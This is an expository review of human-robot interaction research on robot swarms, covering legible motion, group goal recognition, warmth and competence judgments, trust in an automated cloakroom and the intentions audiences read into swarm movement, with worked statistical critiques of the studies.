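
Hamdan and colleagues suggest varying the reason a swarm loses robots, which could show whether people take the cause of a failure into account. For instance, some participants might learn that an enemy had corrupted the swarm's algorithms, and others that rough terrain had damaged some robots. Corrupted algorithms could affect every robot, whereas terrain mainly threatens the robots that cross it. If participants lost more trust in the surviving robots after hearing about the corrupted algorithms, they would be judging how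 far the fault was likely to spread. If they lost the same amount in both cases, they would probably be extending their distrust to the survivors without considering the cause.

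## Whether watchers can tell what a group of robots is trying to do

Even when a swarm is working perfectly, the people around it may not be able to tell where it is going. An operator may have a display that shows the destination, but someone who shares a warehouse floor with the robots usually has to infer it from their movement. Researchers first developed a formal account of legibility, or how easily watchers can make that inference, for single robots.

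### Inferring one robot's goal from its path

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. They assume that observers expect robots to move efficiently, and so consider a path exponentially less likely as its length, or another measure of inefficiency, increases.

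Suppose the robot has moved from its start, S, to a point Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for a particular goal, G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[cost so far + V(Q)]) / exp(−V(S))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. V(Q) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from Q, and V(S) is the lowest possible cost from the start. The fraction therefore compares a trip to G by way of Q with the best possible trip to G. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out:

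P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(S) − V(Q))

If the cost is length in metres, V(S) − V(Q) is how many metres closer the robot has come to the goal.

In an invented example, two boxes stand 4 metres ahead of a robot, one 1 metre to the left and the other 1 metre to the right. The robot is going to the right-hand box, but an observer initially thinks both boxes are equally likely targets. The robot can take a direct path, which passes through a point 2 metres ahead and half a metre to the right, or an exaggerated path, which passes 1.5 metres to the right before turning back towards the box. The table shows what the observer should think when the robot is 2 metres ahead of its start.

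| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Metres closer to the right-hand box | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Metres closer to the left-hand box | 1.62 | 0.92 |
| Weight for the right-hand box | exp(2.06) = 7.9 | exp(2.06) = 7.9 |
| Weight for the left-hand box | exp(1.62) = 5.1 | exp(0.92) = 2.5 |
| Probability of the right-hand box | 7.9 / 13.0 = 61% | 7.9 / 10.4 = 76% |
| Length of the whole path | 4.1 metres | 4.6 metres |

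The exaggerated path is more legible because it makes the left-hand box a less plausible goal, even though it brings the robot no closer to the right-hand box.

The observer's expectations also affect the estimate. If the observer knew that this robot went to the left-hand box three times out of four, the probability that it was heading for the right-hand box would be only 34% on the direct path and 51% on the exaggerated one.

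Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by averaging the probability of the true goal along it. They give early moments more weight because learning the goal only when the robot arrives is of little use.

Motion is predictable if it matches the path an observer would expect from already knowing the goal, which is the opposite inference. In this example, the direct path is more predictable, and someone who knew where the robot was going might find the detour odd.

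To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. People identified the goal sooner and more reliably from legible paths. They scored an average of 6.75 with legible paths and 5.73 with predictable ones, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. However, the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

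The predictable paths matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for an object, each described a different path. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would have to keep its large hand from knocking something over. The model works only if the designer knows what observers consider efficient, and few people are likely to have a clear idea of how 20 robots would move efficiently at once.

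In a second experiment, legibility rose as the path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the robot's goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal on the screen.

### What changes with a group

Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024), in *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, call a group of robots legible if an observer can tell from its motion alone where the group is going (its spatial goal) and how the robots are arranging themselves relative to each other (its coordination objective). For example, someone standing near a doorway might want to know whether the robots are coming towards it and whether they will bunch up or spread out there.

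More robots can provide more evidence about the spatial goal. On the direct path in the example, the odds in favour of the right-hand box were about 1.55 to 1. If five robots gave equally strong evidence and each chose its path independently, multiplying the odds would give about 9 to 1, or 90%. But flocking robots copy their neighbours' headings, so five parallel paths may provide little more evidence than one. An observer who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

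### Recognising where a group is going

Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini (2019), in *Communication Through Motion*, tested 15 people in virtual reality. Three groups of 20 robots, each group a different colour, took a minute to travel to their goals, and participants tried to name each group's goal as early as they could. There were seven possible goals, and two groups could share one. The researchers varied three features of the motion:

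- Trajectory: the centre of the group followed either a straight line or an arc.
- Dispersion: the robots tried to stay either about 1 metre or about 4 metres apart.
- Stiffness: the forces that kept the robots at this distance were either weak or strong.

On average, people correctly identified 1.47 of the three goals when the groups moved in straight lines, but only 0.35 when they moved in arcs. Guessing at random among seven possible goals would give 0.43, so people did no better than chance with arcs. They identified more goals when the spacing was wide than when it was narrow.

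In the trials where people got all three goals right, they took an average of 39 seconds with weak forces and 46 seconds with strong ones.

A detour can make a goal clearer when it leads away from the alternatives, but these arcs curved left or right at random, so they often pointed towards the wrong goal. Every goal the groups went to also had another goal on each side. Dragan and Srinivasa's model implies that the direct path is the most legible in that case, because a detour in either direction suggests a neighbouring goal.

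The evidence on spacing is less consistent. *Understanding Multi-Robot Systems* (2019), an earlier experiment with a single group, found that spacing affected how quickly people recognised the goal but not whether they identified it correctly. The 2024 paper recommends keeping robots close together, although wide spacing had worked best with three groups. Its own experiment compared types of coordination without varying spacing separately, so it does not show which spacing works better.

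That experiment showed that the task can be easy. Twenty-one students and researchers from an engineering department watched one group of 5 or 15 robots move in a straight line towards one of five goals. They identified the right goal in 166 of 168 trials. When they also had to say how the robots were coordinating, they still identified the right goal in 123 of 126 trials.

People did far worse in the 2019 study, getting only about half the goals right even when the groups moved in straight lines. They had more goals to choose from, but they also had to divide their attention among three groups. A motion that is almost perfectly legible by itself may therefore be hard to read in a busy place.

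Kim and Follmer (2021), in *Generating Legible and Glanceable Swarm Robot Motion*, compared three ways for a swarm to signal its goal: the robots' trajectory, collective behaviour and density. They measured legibility and also glanceability, which is how well people can predict the goal before focusing their attention on the robots. Collective behaviour was the most legible overall, while trajectory worked best at a glance.

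According to Capelli and colleagues, the most legible behaviour in Kim and Follmer's study was gathering at a single point. One likely reason is that watchers can see where converging robots' paths will cross, whereas a flock moving in parallel shows its direction but not how far it will go. Kim and Follmer suggest combining signals to suit the situation. For example, a warehouse worker who is busy with something else may benefit most from a clear trajectory, while someone watching the swarm closely may learn more from how the robots gather.

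### Recognising how the robots coordinate

In the second part of the 2024 experiment, participants had to recognise three coordination objectives after watching an example of each:

- Consensus: each robot moves towards the average position of its neighbours, so the group gathers at one point.
- Formation: the robots keep set distances from each other to make a shape. Five robots made a pentagon, and 15 made an octagon around a heptagon.
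- Coverage: each robot takes responsibility for the part of the floor nearest to it and moves to the centre of that part, with important places counting for more. The group spreads out around the goal.

The groups were not entirely leaderless, because an invisible virtual robot led the consensus and formation groups to their goals.

| | Correct answers | Average time with 5 robots (seconds) | Average time with 15 robots (seconds) |
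|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 37 of 42 (88%) | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Coverage | 28 of 42 (67%) | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| Formation | 21 of 42 (50%) | 19.8 | 12.4 |

Overall, 68% of answers were correct, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. People did better with 15 robots (79%) than with five (57%). The times are for correct answers only. The paper prints 18 correct answers for coverage, but its totals imply 28.

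Capelli and colleagues conclude that people can recognise coordination objectives, but their overall result is weak evidence that people recognised anything beyond how tightly the robots were packed. Someone who could tell only whether the robots were tightly packed or spread out would always recognise consensus but have to guess between formation and coverage, and so would score 67% on average. The higher score with 15 robots suggests that some people could also tell formation from coverage.

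The paper does not report which wrong answers people gave, but their comments suggest that they confused formation with coverage because both took up a similar amount of space. The researchers had deliberately chosen settings for coverage that made the two similar in size. They had also dropped a fourth objective, a version of coverage in which the important area moves, because it looked too much like consensus in early tests. People might recognise fewer objectives in a real swarm, where nobody has removed the most confusing objectives or shown people examples first.

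Participants also misjudged which objective was hardest. Fifteen of the 21 chose coverage, although they made more mistakes with formation. The five robots formed a pentagon, which is obvious from above but looked like a loose scatter to participants watching from standing height. The formation also took a long time to become recognisable. An operator with a map might therefore recognise a formation that looks disordered to a person on the floor.

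### Why a group is easier to perceive than its members

People can track only about three to five moving objects at once, according to research summarised in Mobility Engineering's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*. They tend to perceive a larger number as a group, and can quickly estimate its average motion, size and orientation. They are also good at judging where its centre is.

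Averages are easier to judge partly because errors cancel out. If an observer misjudges each robot's position by about 1 metre, and the errors are independent, their estimate of the centre of 16 robots will be off by about 25 centimetres (1/√16 metres). Adding robots makes this estimate more accurate, even though following every robot becomes harder.

This helps to explain the results in virtual reality. To recognise a spatial goal, people mostly need the group's centre and average direction. A formation depends on the distances between robots, which an average does not preserve. A group of five robots has 10 pairs and a group of 15 has 105, so people who checked the pairs should have found the larger group much harder. They found it easier, which suggests that they were judging its overall outline or density. However, the perception research is also limited, because most experiments on groups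 used brief displays of still images.

Brown, Goodrich and colleagues argue in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* that people naturally perceive a swarm's collective state, a stable pattern such as a flock or a torus (a rotating ring). They say an observer can tell a flock from a torus by watching 20% of the robots for two simulation steps, or 2% for 20 steps. A few robots are enough because members of a torus keep turning, while members of a flock travel in roughly the same direction.

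Brown and colleagues based this claim on their own judgement of pictures of the robots' paths and on a simple computer classifier that used each robot's turning rate and number of neighbours. Their evidence shows that a small sample contains enough information to identify the pattern, but not that people can use that information. People might also need to recognise things other than a flock or torus. In Harvey, Merrick and Abbass's *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* (2018), people took different amounts of time to answer different questions about whether simulated agents were swarming, which suggests that even this basic judgement may have several parts.

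Observers who correctly recognise a swarm's pattern still need another source of information to learn its purpose. Brown and colleagues note that a swarm moving in a torus could be monitoring a perimeter or just waiting for orders, and that a flock could be travelling somewhere or searching as it goes.

### Why legible robots are not necessarily trustworthy

Legible motion, which makes a swarm's goal easy to recognize, can reveal that the goal is a bad one. If a swarm of drones flies straight at a crowd, people who quickly understand what it is doing should trust it less. Legibility can therefore improve the calibration of trust, but a designer who measured only whether trust had risen would count it as a failure.

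*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legible motion to motion that misleads observers. In the example with two boxes, a robot bound for the right-hand box could first go 1.5 metres to the left. When it was 2 metres ahead of its start, the observer would give the true goal a probability of only 24%. Observers who have learned that a robot's movements reveal its goal would be easier to fool.

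Even honest signals can take extra time and battery power. The exaggerated path in the example was 11% longer than the direct one, and robots could use even more of both if they move purely to communicate. *Motion-based communication for robotic swarms in exploration missions* tested nine such motions, each meant to tell an operator something about the mission, on 98 people online and found that some conveyed their messages better than others. If a swarm often interrupted its exploration to send these messages, they would need to save the operator enough time or trouble to make up for the delay.

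Few of these studies measured trust. The clearest comparison comes from *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested a single robot. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with the robot, working out which coloured cup it was reaching for and fetching the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional" motion, which reached the cup without hitting anything but took no account of the observer.

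When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They did not finish the order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back to check their choice. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion, but they did not trust it significantly more than the predictable motion. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference.

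People trusted the functional motion significantly less than either of the others. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen functional paths with low legibility, some of which seemed to head for the wrong cup. The result therefore shows that confusing motion can damage trust, but not that making reasonably clear motion clearer will increase it.

Capelli and colleagues did not measure trust in either the 2019 study with three groups or the 2024 study, so neither can show whether people who correctly tell what a group is trying to do also trust it more. The cloakroom experiment in *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* measured trust in a swarm and found that the style of motion affected trust less than performance did. But whether the robots moved in a grid or more freely did affect how predictable people found them.

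## Whether movement or performance decides how a swarm is judged

In one recent experiment, observers' preferences among search swarms depended far more on how friendly and capable the robots seemed than on how quickly they finished. In another, the automated cloakroom mentioned earlier, the researchers concluded that trust depended on performance and reliability rather than on how the robots moved. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different attitudes and neither varied movement and performance independently.

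### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists have found that people judge each other mainly on competence and warmth. Competence is apparent ability, such as skill or intelligence, and warmth is apparent good intent, such as friendliness or helpfulness. People prefer to deal with those who seem to have both, and tend to be cautious with those who seem competent but cold.

Competence roughly matches performance and warmth roughly matches purpose, two of the three grounds for trusting automation described earlier. Neither matches the third ground, process, which is how the machine works.

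*Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* applied these dimensions to a single autonomous robot. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) extended them to a group in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*.

### A search swarm in 125 versions

Ten simulated robots, each 7 centimetres across, searched a square arena 1.5 metres wide for a hidden circular target. Their goal was to get all ten robots into the circle as quickly as possible. They had no leader, and each could exchange messages only with robots up to 36 centimetres away. A coloured light showed which of three things a robot was doing:

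- Exploring (blue): it drove straight ahead and turned when it met a wall or another robot.
- Sharing (red): once it had found the target, or heard about it from a neighbour, it broadcast the location for a set time while continuing to explore.
- Moving to the target (green): it drove to the circle and stayed there.

Miyauchi and colleagues combined five speeds, five separation distances and five sharing times to make 125 versions of the swarm. The versions took between 13 and 103 seconds to finish.

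Ninety people recruited online each watched 15 randomly chosen versions. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for warmth (whether the robots seemed friendly, approachable or cooperative) and for competence (whether they seemed capable, effective and intelligent). They also rated how much they would like the robots as a team. The table shows how much the fitted model's predicted ratings change when one setting goes from its lowest value to its highest.

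| Setting | Change in warmth | Change in competence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (5 to 15 cm per second) | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Separation (4 to 36 cm) | +0.35 | +0.58 (significant) |
| Sharing time (0 to 16 seconds) | +0.69 (significant) | −0.21 |

Longer sharing made the robots seem warmer, and wider spacing made them seem more competent. Both effects were modest, since even the most extreme change in a setting shifted ratings by less than half of their standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

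The effect on warmth comes partly from the wording of the question, which asked how "cooperative" the robots were. Telling others where the target is counts as cooperation by almost any definition. Observers could also see when robots were sharing, because a red light signaled it, so the result does not show that they judged warmth from movement alone.

The observers' comments suggest that they also noticed that sharing delayed the robots in reaching the target. A robot that knew where the target was kept driving around until its sharing time ran out, and one observer described warm behaviour as "not going to the target straight away and moving around to share". *Human Perceptions of Warmth and Competence in Swarm Robot Behavior* (2026), a short paper on the same 90 observers, adds that people mentioned "welcoming" and "not leaving any robot behind".

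Miyauchi and colleagues conclude that speed affected neither dimension, but their data don't rule out an effect on competence. The margin of error for that effect runs from about −0.3 to +0.6 points across the range of speeds, and the upper end is as large as the effect of spacing. Speed may also change impressions that these two questions don't measure. Kim and Follmer (2017), in *UbiSwarm*, found that the speed of a group of small robots affected how urgent and alive it seemed.

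### Why finishing quickly seemed to matter so little

Miyauchi and colleagues then tested how well warmth, competence and completion time predicted which teams people preferred. They standardized all three, so each number below is the change in preference associated with an increase of one standard deviation.

| Predictor | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 0.92 |
| Perceived warmth | 0.74 |
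| Finishing faster | 0.12 |

They conclude that social perceptions drove preferences more strongly than performance did. But the model holds perceived warmth and competence constant, so the 0.12 measures only the additional effect of finishing faster. If someone sees a swarm finish quickly, decides that it is competent and therefore prefers it, performance has influenced that preference, but this influence appears in the model as an effect of perceived competence.

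This is the difference between a direct and an indirect effect, which also came up in the experiment on drones that recommended targets. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that finishing one standard deviation faster raises perceived competence by half a standard deviation. The indirect effect would then be 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46, and the total effect of finishing faster would be 0.46 + 0.12 = 0.58. The model's direct effect of 0.12 would be about a fifth of that total.

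Spacing probably had a sizeable indirect effect on competence ratings, through performance. To rate competence, observers judged how "effective" the robots were, which is close to judging how well they performed. Miyauchi and colleagues also report that wider spacing improved performance, because a spread-out team covered more ground and found the target sooner. Observers who called such a team competent may have been reacting to its success rather than its spacing.

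The ratings of a team's warmth and competence also had an advantage over the timings as predictors of its appeal as a team, because the same person gave all three ratings within moments. Anyone who liked a team could have marked it up on all three. The model adjusted for people who rate everything generously, but not for a liking for one particular team. Using half of the observers' impressions to predict the other half's preferences would remove this problem. The existing data would allow this test, though it would be rough because each version had only about 11 raters.

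The findings on warmth are the better evidence that something besides performance mattered. Longer sharing made teams seem warmer but not more competent, and people preferred warmer teams even when competence and completion time were equal. A general liking for certain teams could still explain part of the link between warmth and preference.

Ignoring finishing time may have been sensible. The robots started in random places and the target appeared at random, so a good team could be slow because its target was in an awkward corner. After one run, an observer choosing a future teammate might learn more from how well the robots spread out and shared information than from how long they took.

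Preference is also different from trust, because a person can prefer one team to 14 others without trusting any of them with something important. Nobody in this study depended on a swarm or lost anything if it was slow.

### When people joined the swarm

In a second study, 16 people came to a laboratory and each used a keyboard to drive one of the ten robots. They decided when their robot should share the target's location and when it should go there, while the other nine ran by themselves. The participants were closer to team members than to operators, the term Miyauchi and colleagues use. Each round lasted up to 60 seconds, and participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each successful one.

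The researchers had sorted the 125 versions into four groups by whether their ratings in the first study were high or low for warmth and for competence. They then used the combined scores to pick ten versions from each group. Every participant played 20 rounds, five with teams from each group.

| Group, based on the observers' ratings | Warmth in the second study | Competence in the second study |
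|---|---|---|
| High warmth, high competence | 5.01 | 5.91 |
| Low warmth, high competence | 3.90 | 5.09 |
| High warmth, low competence | 5.18 | 4.30 |
| Low warmth, low competence | 4.38 | 4.59 |

The groups that observers had found warm again scored higher for warmth than the other two, and those they had found competent again scored higher for competence. This is encouraging because the ratings came from new people in a different role. But the result is probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because they treat 320 ratings from 16 people as independent.

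Some ratings also shifted, with teams that had scored high on both dimensions now scoring lower on both, and teams that had scored low on both now scoring higher. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to taking part. A simpler explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. A high score usually reflects both real quality and luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement.

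Luck could easily have affected these ratings. If individual ratings vary by about 1.5 points, the average of 11 ratings is typically off by about 0.45 points. If the real differences between teams have a standard deviation of 0.5, a team that scored one point above average would really be only about 0.55 points above it, on average. New observers would then rate it almost half a point lower, even if they judged it in the same way as the first group.

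The overall averages fit this explanation. Across the four groups, ratings averaged 4.7 for warmth and 5.1 for competence in the first study, and 4.6 and 5.0 in the second. The averages barely changed, even though the two extremes moved towards the middle.

Research on human groups suggests that people tend to see members of their own group as warmer than outsiders. Joining a team should therefore have made it seem warmer, but the teams that had scored high on both dimensions came to seem less warm. Researchers could test whether taking part changes people's impressions by having new observers rate the same 40 teams. If the observers' ratings changed in the same way, taking part would not be the cause.

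The second study also did not retest the finding about preference. Participants met a new team in every round, so the researchers asked instead about joint effort, meaning a sense of belonging to the team. The claim that impressions matter more than performance therefore comes entirely from people who only watched.

### The automated cloakroom

In *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust*, Abu-Aisheh and colleagues at the University of Bristol asked participants to hand an item to a group of real robots, leave while the robots stored it, and come back to collect it, so the participants had something to lose. The researchers ran 20 trials with people who were new to swarms.

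In *The Future of Swarm Robotics*, a podcast episode from the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, Abu-Aisheh describes the two versions of the cloakroom. In the structured version, the robots turned at right angles and went straight to the storage box. In the organic version, they moved at angles that seemed random, as though they were adapting as they went. Both versions took the same time. Participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked, and filled in a questionnaire on reliability, predictability, familiarity and trust in the developers.

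Motion affected how predictable people found the robots, but the researchers concluded that it was not what drove their trust.

Holding performance equal was the right way to test motion, because it ensured that any difference in trust did not come from one version being quicker. But the experiment had no cloakroom that lost coats or took twice as long, so it cannot show how much trust would change if performance did. The claim about performance has to rest on people's ratings and the reasons they gave. According to Abu-Aisheh, people who saw either kind of motion thought the system was reliable because it had stored their item safely and brought it back.

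Those reasons deserve some weight, but people do not always know what has influenced them. A customer who felt uneasy about a robot's wandering path might still mention the returned coat because it is the more obvious reason to give. If people who rated the cloakroom as more reliable also trusted it more, the finding would have the same weakness as the preference ratings for the search swarm, since each person gave both answers on the same occasion.

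The cloakroom study's result for motion is also tentative. If ten people used each version, a difference in trust had to be about 1.3 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a seven-point scale, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Spacing in the search swarm shifted competence ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations. The cloakroom study would have had about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect of that size, and detecting it reliably would take around 110 people per version. The odds would be better if each person used both versions, but the study could still easily miss such an effect.

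So 20 trials can rule out a very large effect of motion on trust, but not smaller effects the size of those Miyauchi and colleagues found. The effect on predictability was presumably bigger, which makes sense because predictability is a direct judgement about movement.

The researchers' presence may have hidden an effect too. Abu-Aisheh recalls that participants most often said they trusted the human in the room and were not sure they would have trusted the robots alone. The robots' movements hardly matter to someone who expects the researcher to retrieve their coat if something goes wrong. The same cloakroom might give a different result in an unstaffed lobby.

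### How both results could be right

Movement affected performance in the search task but not in the cloakroom. Spacing and sharing helped the search swarm find its target, so an observer who paid attention to them also learned about the swarm's ability. In the cloakroom, the researchers had arranged for coats to come back in the same time whichever route the robot took, so customers had little reason to care whether it turned at right angles.

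The cloakroom's result was also much easier to judge, because the customer either had the coat or did not. An observer of the search swarm could tell a 13-second run from a 103-second one, but had no standard for a good time and could not separate skill from luck. The operators of flocking swarms described earlier were in a similar position and also relied on how the robots looked.

What counts as good performance depends on a person's role, and for people who share a floor with a swarm, it includes how the robots move. *But where are you going* combines five studies of people who work near mobile robots in a large warehouse. Those workers cared most about the robots' movement, including whether the robots were consistent, kept their distance, gave way to people and signalled that they had detected people nearby. A robot that delivers every parcel on time but cuts across a worker's path has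 performed well for the warehouse but badly for that worker.

The studies also asked different questions. Miyauchi and colleagues asked which team people would like to work with, and friendliness is a reasonable basis for that choice. Abu-Aisheh and colleagues asked about trust in a service that held people's belongings. A customer may find one cloakroom's robots more charming than another's but trust both equally to return a coat.

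An experiment could settle whether movement or performance matters by varying both in the cloakroom. Half of the participants would see structured motion and half organic, and in each half the robots would first bring some people the wrong item. On a second visit, participants could choose whether to hand over an umbrella or a phone. If performance determines trust, those who got the wrong item should keep their phones however the robots moved. If motion matters too, people who received the same service should choose differently depending on which motion they saw. The choice would also measure how much people rely on the swarm rather than how they rate it.

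### What prospective users would leave to a swarm

People who might one day work with swarms give reasons closer to the cloakroom result. For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020) spoke to 37 of them: 23 from three fire and rescue services in the UK and Spain, eight interviewed about storing and sorting goods, and six bridge inspectors and engineers. The researchers asked participants about their work, explained swarm robotics and discussed imaginary uses of it.

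After the sessions, 22 of the 23 fire and rescue participants said they were very or extremely likely to accept help from robots, up from 18 beforehand. Some of that rise may be politeness, because the people asking the questions had just spent the session explaining the technology.

Their conditions for trust mostly concerned results and responsibility. Firefighters wanted robots that worked the first time, gave accurate information and kept time-stamped records for later investigations. Movement came up mainly as a safety issue, since a swarm could get in the way of firefighters or casualties. But none of the 37 was judging a swarm at work, so someone who says in an interview that reliability matters might still lose confidence when a real swarm looks disorganised.

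In all three fields, people were happy to hand over searching, sorting and collecting data, but wanted to make the decisions that depended on judgement themselves. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues call this part of the job "the art of the profession".

| Workplace | Work for the swarm | Decisions for people |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and rescue | Finding casualties, mapping buildings, relaying messages | How to tackle the fire |
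| Charity shop | Sorting and handling donations | What price to charge |
| Bridge inspection | Finding possible defects, surveying confined spaces | How serious a defect is |

Firefighters gave the example of a robot that opens a window, lets in oxygen and makes the fire worse. Bridge inspectors said they judge damage by touch and by tapping the structure with a hammer, and that a change since the last inspection matters more than a single reading. They also feared that a swarm would flag more possible defects than they had time to check.

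Some of these reasons depend on what robots can do. Charity shop staff who doubt that a machine can price a jacket might change their minds after seeing one do it well. But the firefighters also worried about who would be responsible if a swarm saved people many times and then failed once, and better robots would not resolve that. They wanted a person to be accountable for what happened at an incident, even if robots supplied the information.

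In the storage interviews, interviewees from six of the seven types of organisation said they would trust a swarm, though four of the six set conditions. The museum, for example, wanted proof that robots would not damage its collection, and the industrial warehouse wanted safety regulations that did not yet exist. The two space-industry representatives disagreed about whether a swarm could ever be predictable enough for a mission.

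A large retailer was the only one to refuse outright. It already used centrally controlled robots and objected that with a swarm it would not always know where each item was, or why it was there. This objection is about process, a basis for trust separate from warmth and competence. Neither friendlier movement nor a perfect delivery record would resolve it. The retailer would need a way to query the swarm for an item's location and verify the answer.

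## Intentions that people read into swarm motion

Perceived intent is the purpose or attitude that people attribute to a group of robots, whether or not the group has one. For example, people describe robots as hunting, guarding or helping each other even when the group has no purpose. Perceived intent can affect how safe people feel near the robots and what they expect them to do next.

### Drones that seemed to follow people

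Grispino, Lyons and Nguyen (2020), in *Evaluating the Potential of Drone Swarms in Nonverbal HRI Communication*, asked 15 students to watch small drones flying behind a net. Three drones flew in rectangles of different sizes, without coordinating with each other or responding to the students. During the flight, the students were asked to step in different directions and hold each position for five seconds. Afterwards they drew what they had seen and filled in a questionnaire.

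Nearly all the participants felt that the drones had followed them in some way, and most saw some intelligence in the movement. Yet only three called it "calculated", and ten said it had no meaning. The other five thought the drones intended to follow them. One comparison was with bees following a flower, and another was with predators and prey.

Coincidence could easily create this impression. If each drone is equally likely to move left, right, forwards or backwards, there is a 58% chance, or 1 − (3/4)³, that at least one of the three moves the same way as the student. Over four steps, the chance of at least one match is about 97%. The researchers had also told the students to find any meaning behind the flights, which gave them a reason to look for matches.

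The students then saw two formations meant to convey a message. In the first, five drones made an X to block the way. An experimenter secretly steered them to stay in front of the student, and they beeped if the student came too close. Every student saw some meaning in this. Seven thought the drones were trying to stop them moving forward, and four compared them to guards or soldiers. In the second, six drones made an arrow that pointed left or right, but the students rated it about as intelligent as the meaningless rectangles.

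The X moved with the students while the arrow mostly stayed still, so people may read more intent into drones that react to them than into drones that form a symbol. However, every student saw the formations in the same order. The statistical tests also counted answers rather than people, with up to 55 answers in a category, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The three drones in the first flight did not react to each other, so they were hardly a swarm.

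### The same code in three kinds of robot

Between 2022 and 2024, artists and engineers in Montréal staged public performances with three robot swarms. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) use these performances to distinguish two ways a swarm can fail to convey what its designers intended. The reality gap is the difference between the behaviour designers specify and what the robots do. The perceptual gap is the difference between what the robots do and what people think the robots are doing.

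All three swarms ran the same decentralised code, in which each robot followed its own copy of the rules. Two of the behaviours were:

- Fireworks: the robots gather at the centre of the group, spread out and gather again.
- Pursuit: each robot drives forward at a constant speed and turns one way if it detects another robot ahead, and the other way if it does not. The group ends up moving in a circle.

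| | Tabletop robots | Flying robots | Human-scale robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 cm | 30 cm | About as big as a person |
| Usual number on stage | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| One Fireworks cycle (seconds) | 12.0 | 26.9 | 7.6 |
| One lap in Pursuit (seconds) | 7.9 | About 100 | 58 |
| Radial index in Fireworks | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Radial index in Pursuit | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.61 |

The Fireworks cycles differed in length partly because the code counted steps instead of seconds. A cycle took about 158 steps on both the human-scale and the flying robots. The human-scale robots ran 21 steps a second and finished a cycle in about 7.5 seconds, while the flying robots ran 5.9 steps a second and took about 27 seconds.

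The researchers used a radial index to check whether each pattern survived. For each robot, they measured the angle α between its direction of travel and a line pointing outwards from the centre of the group, then averaged cos 2α. A robot moving straight out (0°) or straight in (180°) scores 1, and one circling the centre (90°) scores −1. Fireworks had a positive average and Pursuit a negative one on all three swarms, so both patterns survived. But the two averages were much closer together for the flying robots, so people watching them had a less distinct pattern to recognise.

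### What the audiences saw in them

After three of the performances, 54 people rated all three swarms on 11 statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The table compares the tabletop robots with each of the other swarms, using odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Compared with flying robots | Compared with human-scale robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 3.43 (1.58–7.45) | 5.94 (2.60–13.60) |
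| Hostile | 0.15 (0.05–0.42) | 0.11 (0.04–0.30) |
| Easy to find meaning in the movement | 4.14 (1.87–9.17) | 3.85 (1.70–8.72) |
| Comfortable to be near | 2.51 (1.15–5.49) | 4.26 (1.89–9.58) |

An odds ratio of 3.43 means that someone with an even chance of giving the flying robots at least a 4 for sympathy has odds of 3.43 to 1, or a 77% chance, of rating the tabletop robots that highly. They are therefore more likely to do so, but not 3.43 times as likely. Someone with an even chance of giving the flying robots a particular hostility rating has a 13% chance of giving it to the tabletop ones.

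The tabletop robots scored higher on some measures, but the swarms did not differ significantly on others, such as how impressive they were or how much emotion they caused. In open-ended answers, people compared the tabletop robots to ants, cells and schools of fish, and often mentioned cooperation and mutual help. The flying robots reminded them of jellyfish and birds, but also of military machines. The human-scale robots, which had moving arms, reminded them of dancers and swans, but also of intruders.

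It is impossible to tell which features of the swarms produced these differences. The tabletop robots were smaller, more numerous and confined to a table, and only they performed the full set of 12 behaviours. The swarms also differed in their coverings, sounds, staging and how close they came to the audience. Two versions each of just five features (size, appearance, sound, staging and motion) would make 32 combinations, and the audience saw three. People may have found the tabletop robots less hostile because of how they moved, or because robots 2 centimetres across were too small to do much harm.

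Imran and colleagues acknowledge this, since the artists and engineers developed all these features together. Changing only the number of steps in a Fireworks cycle would begin to separate them. The human-scale robots could then perform the cycle in 8 or 27 seconds with the same bodies, costumes and music.

The staging may have had a large effect on how hostile the robots seemed. The median hostility rating for the human-scale robots was 0 at the first performance, 3 at the second and 1 at the third. At the second, some people thought the robots were dominating the human performers. But only 12 people answered the questionnaire that time, and the rise was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

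The questionnaire also did not measure the perceptual gap directly. People rated how easily they could find meaning in the movement, but nobody checked whether that meaning matched what the robots were doing. A high rating could therefore go with a wide gap. For example, someone who confidently saw the tabletop robots helping each other would have given a high rating, although the code contained no rule about helping.

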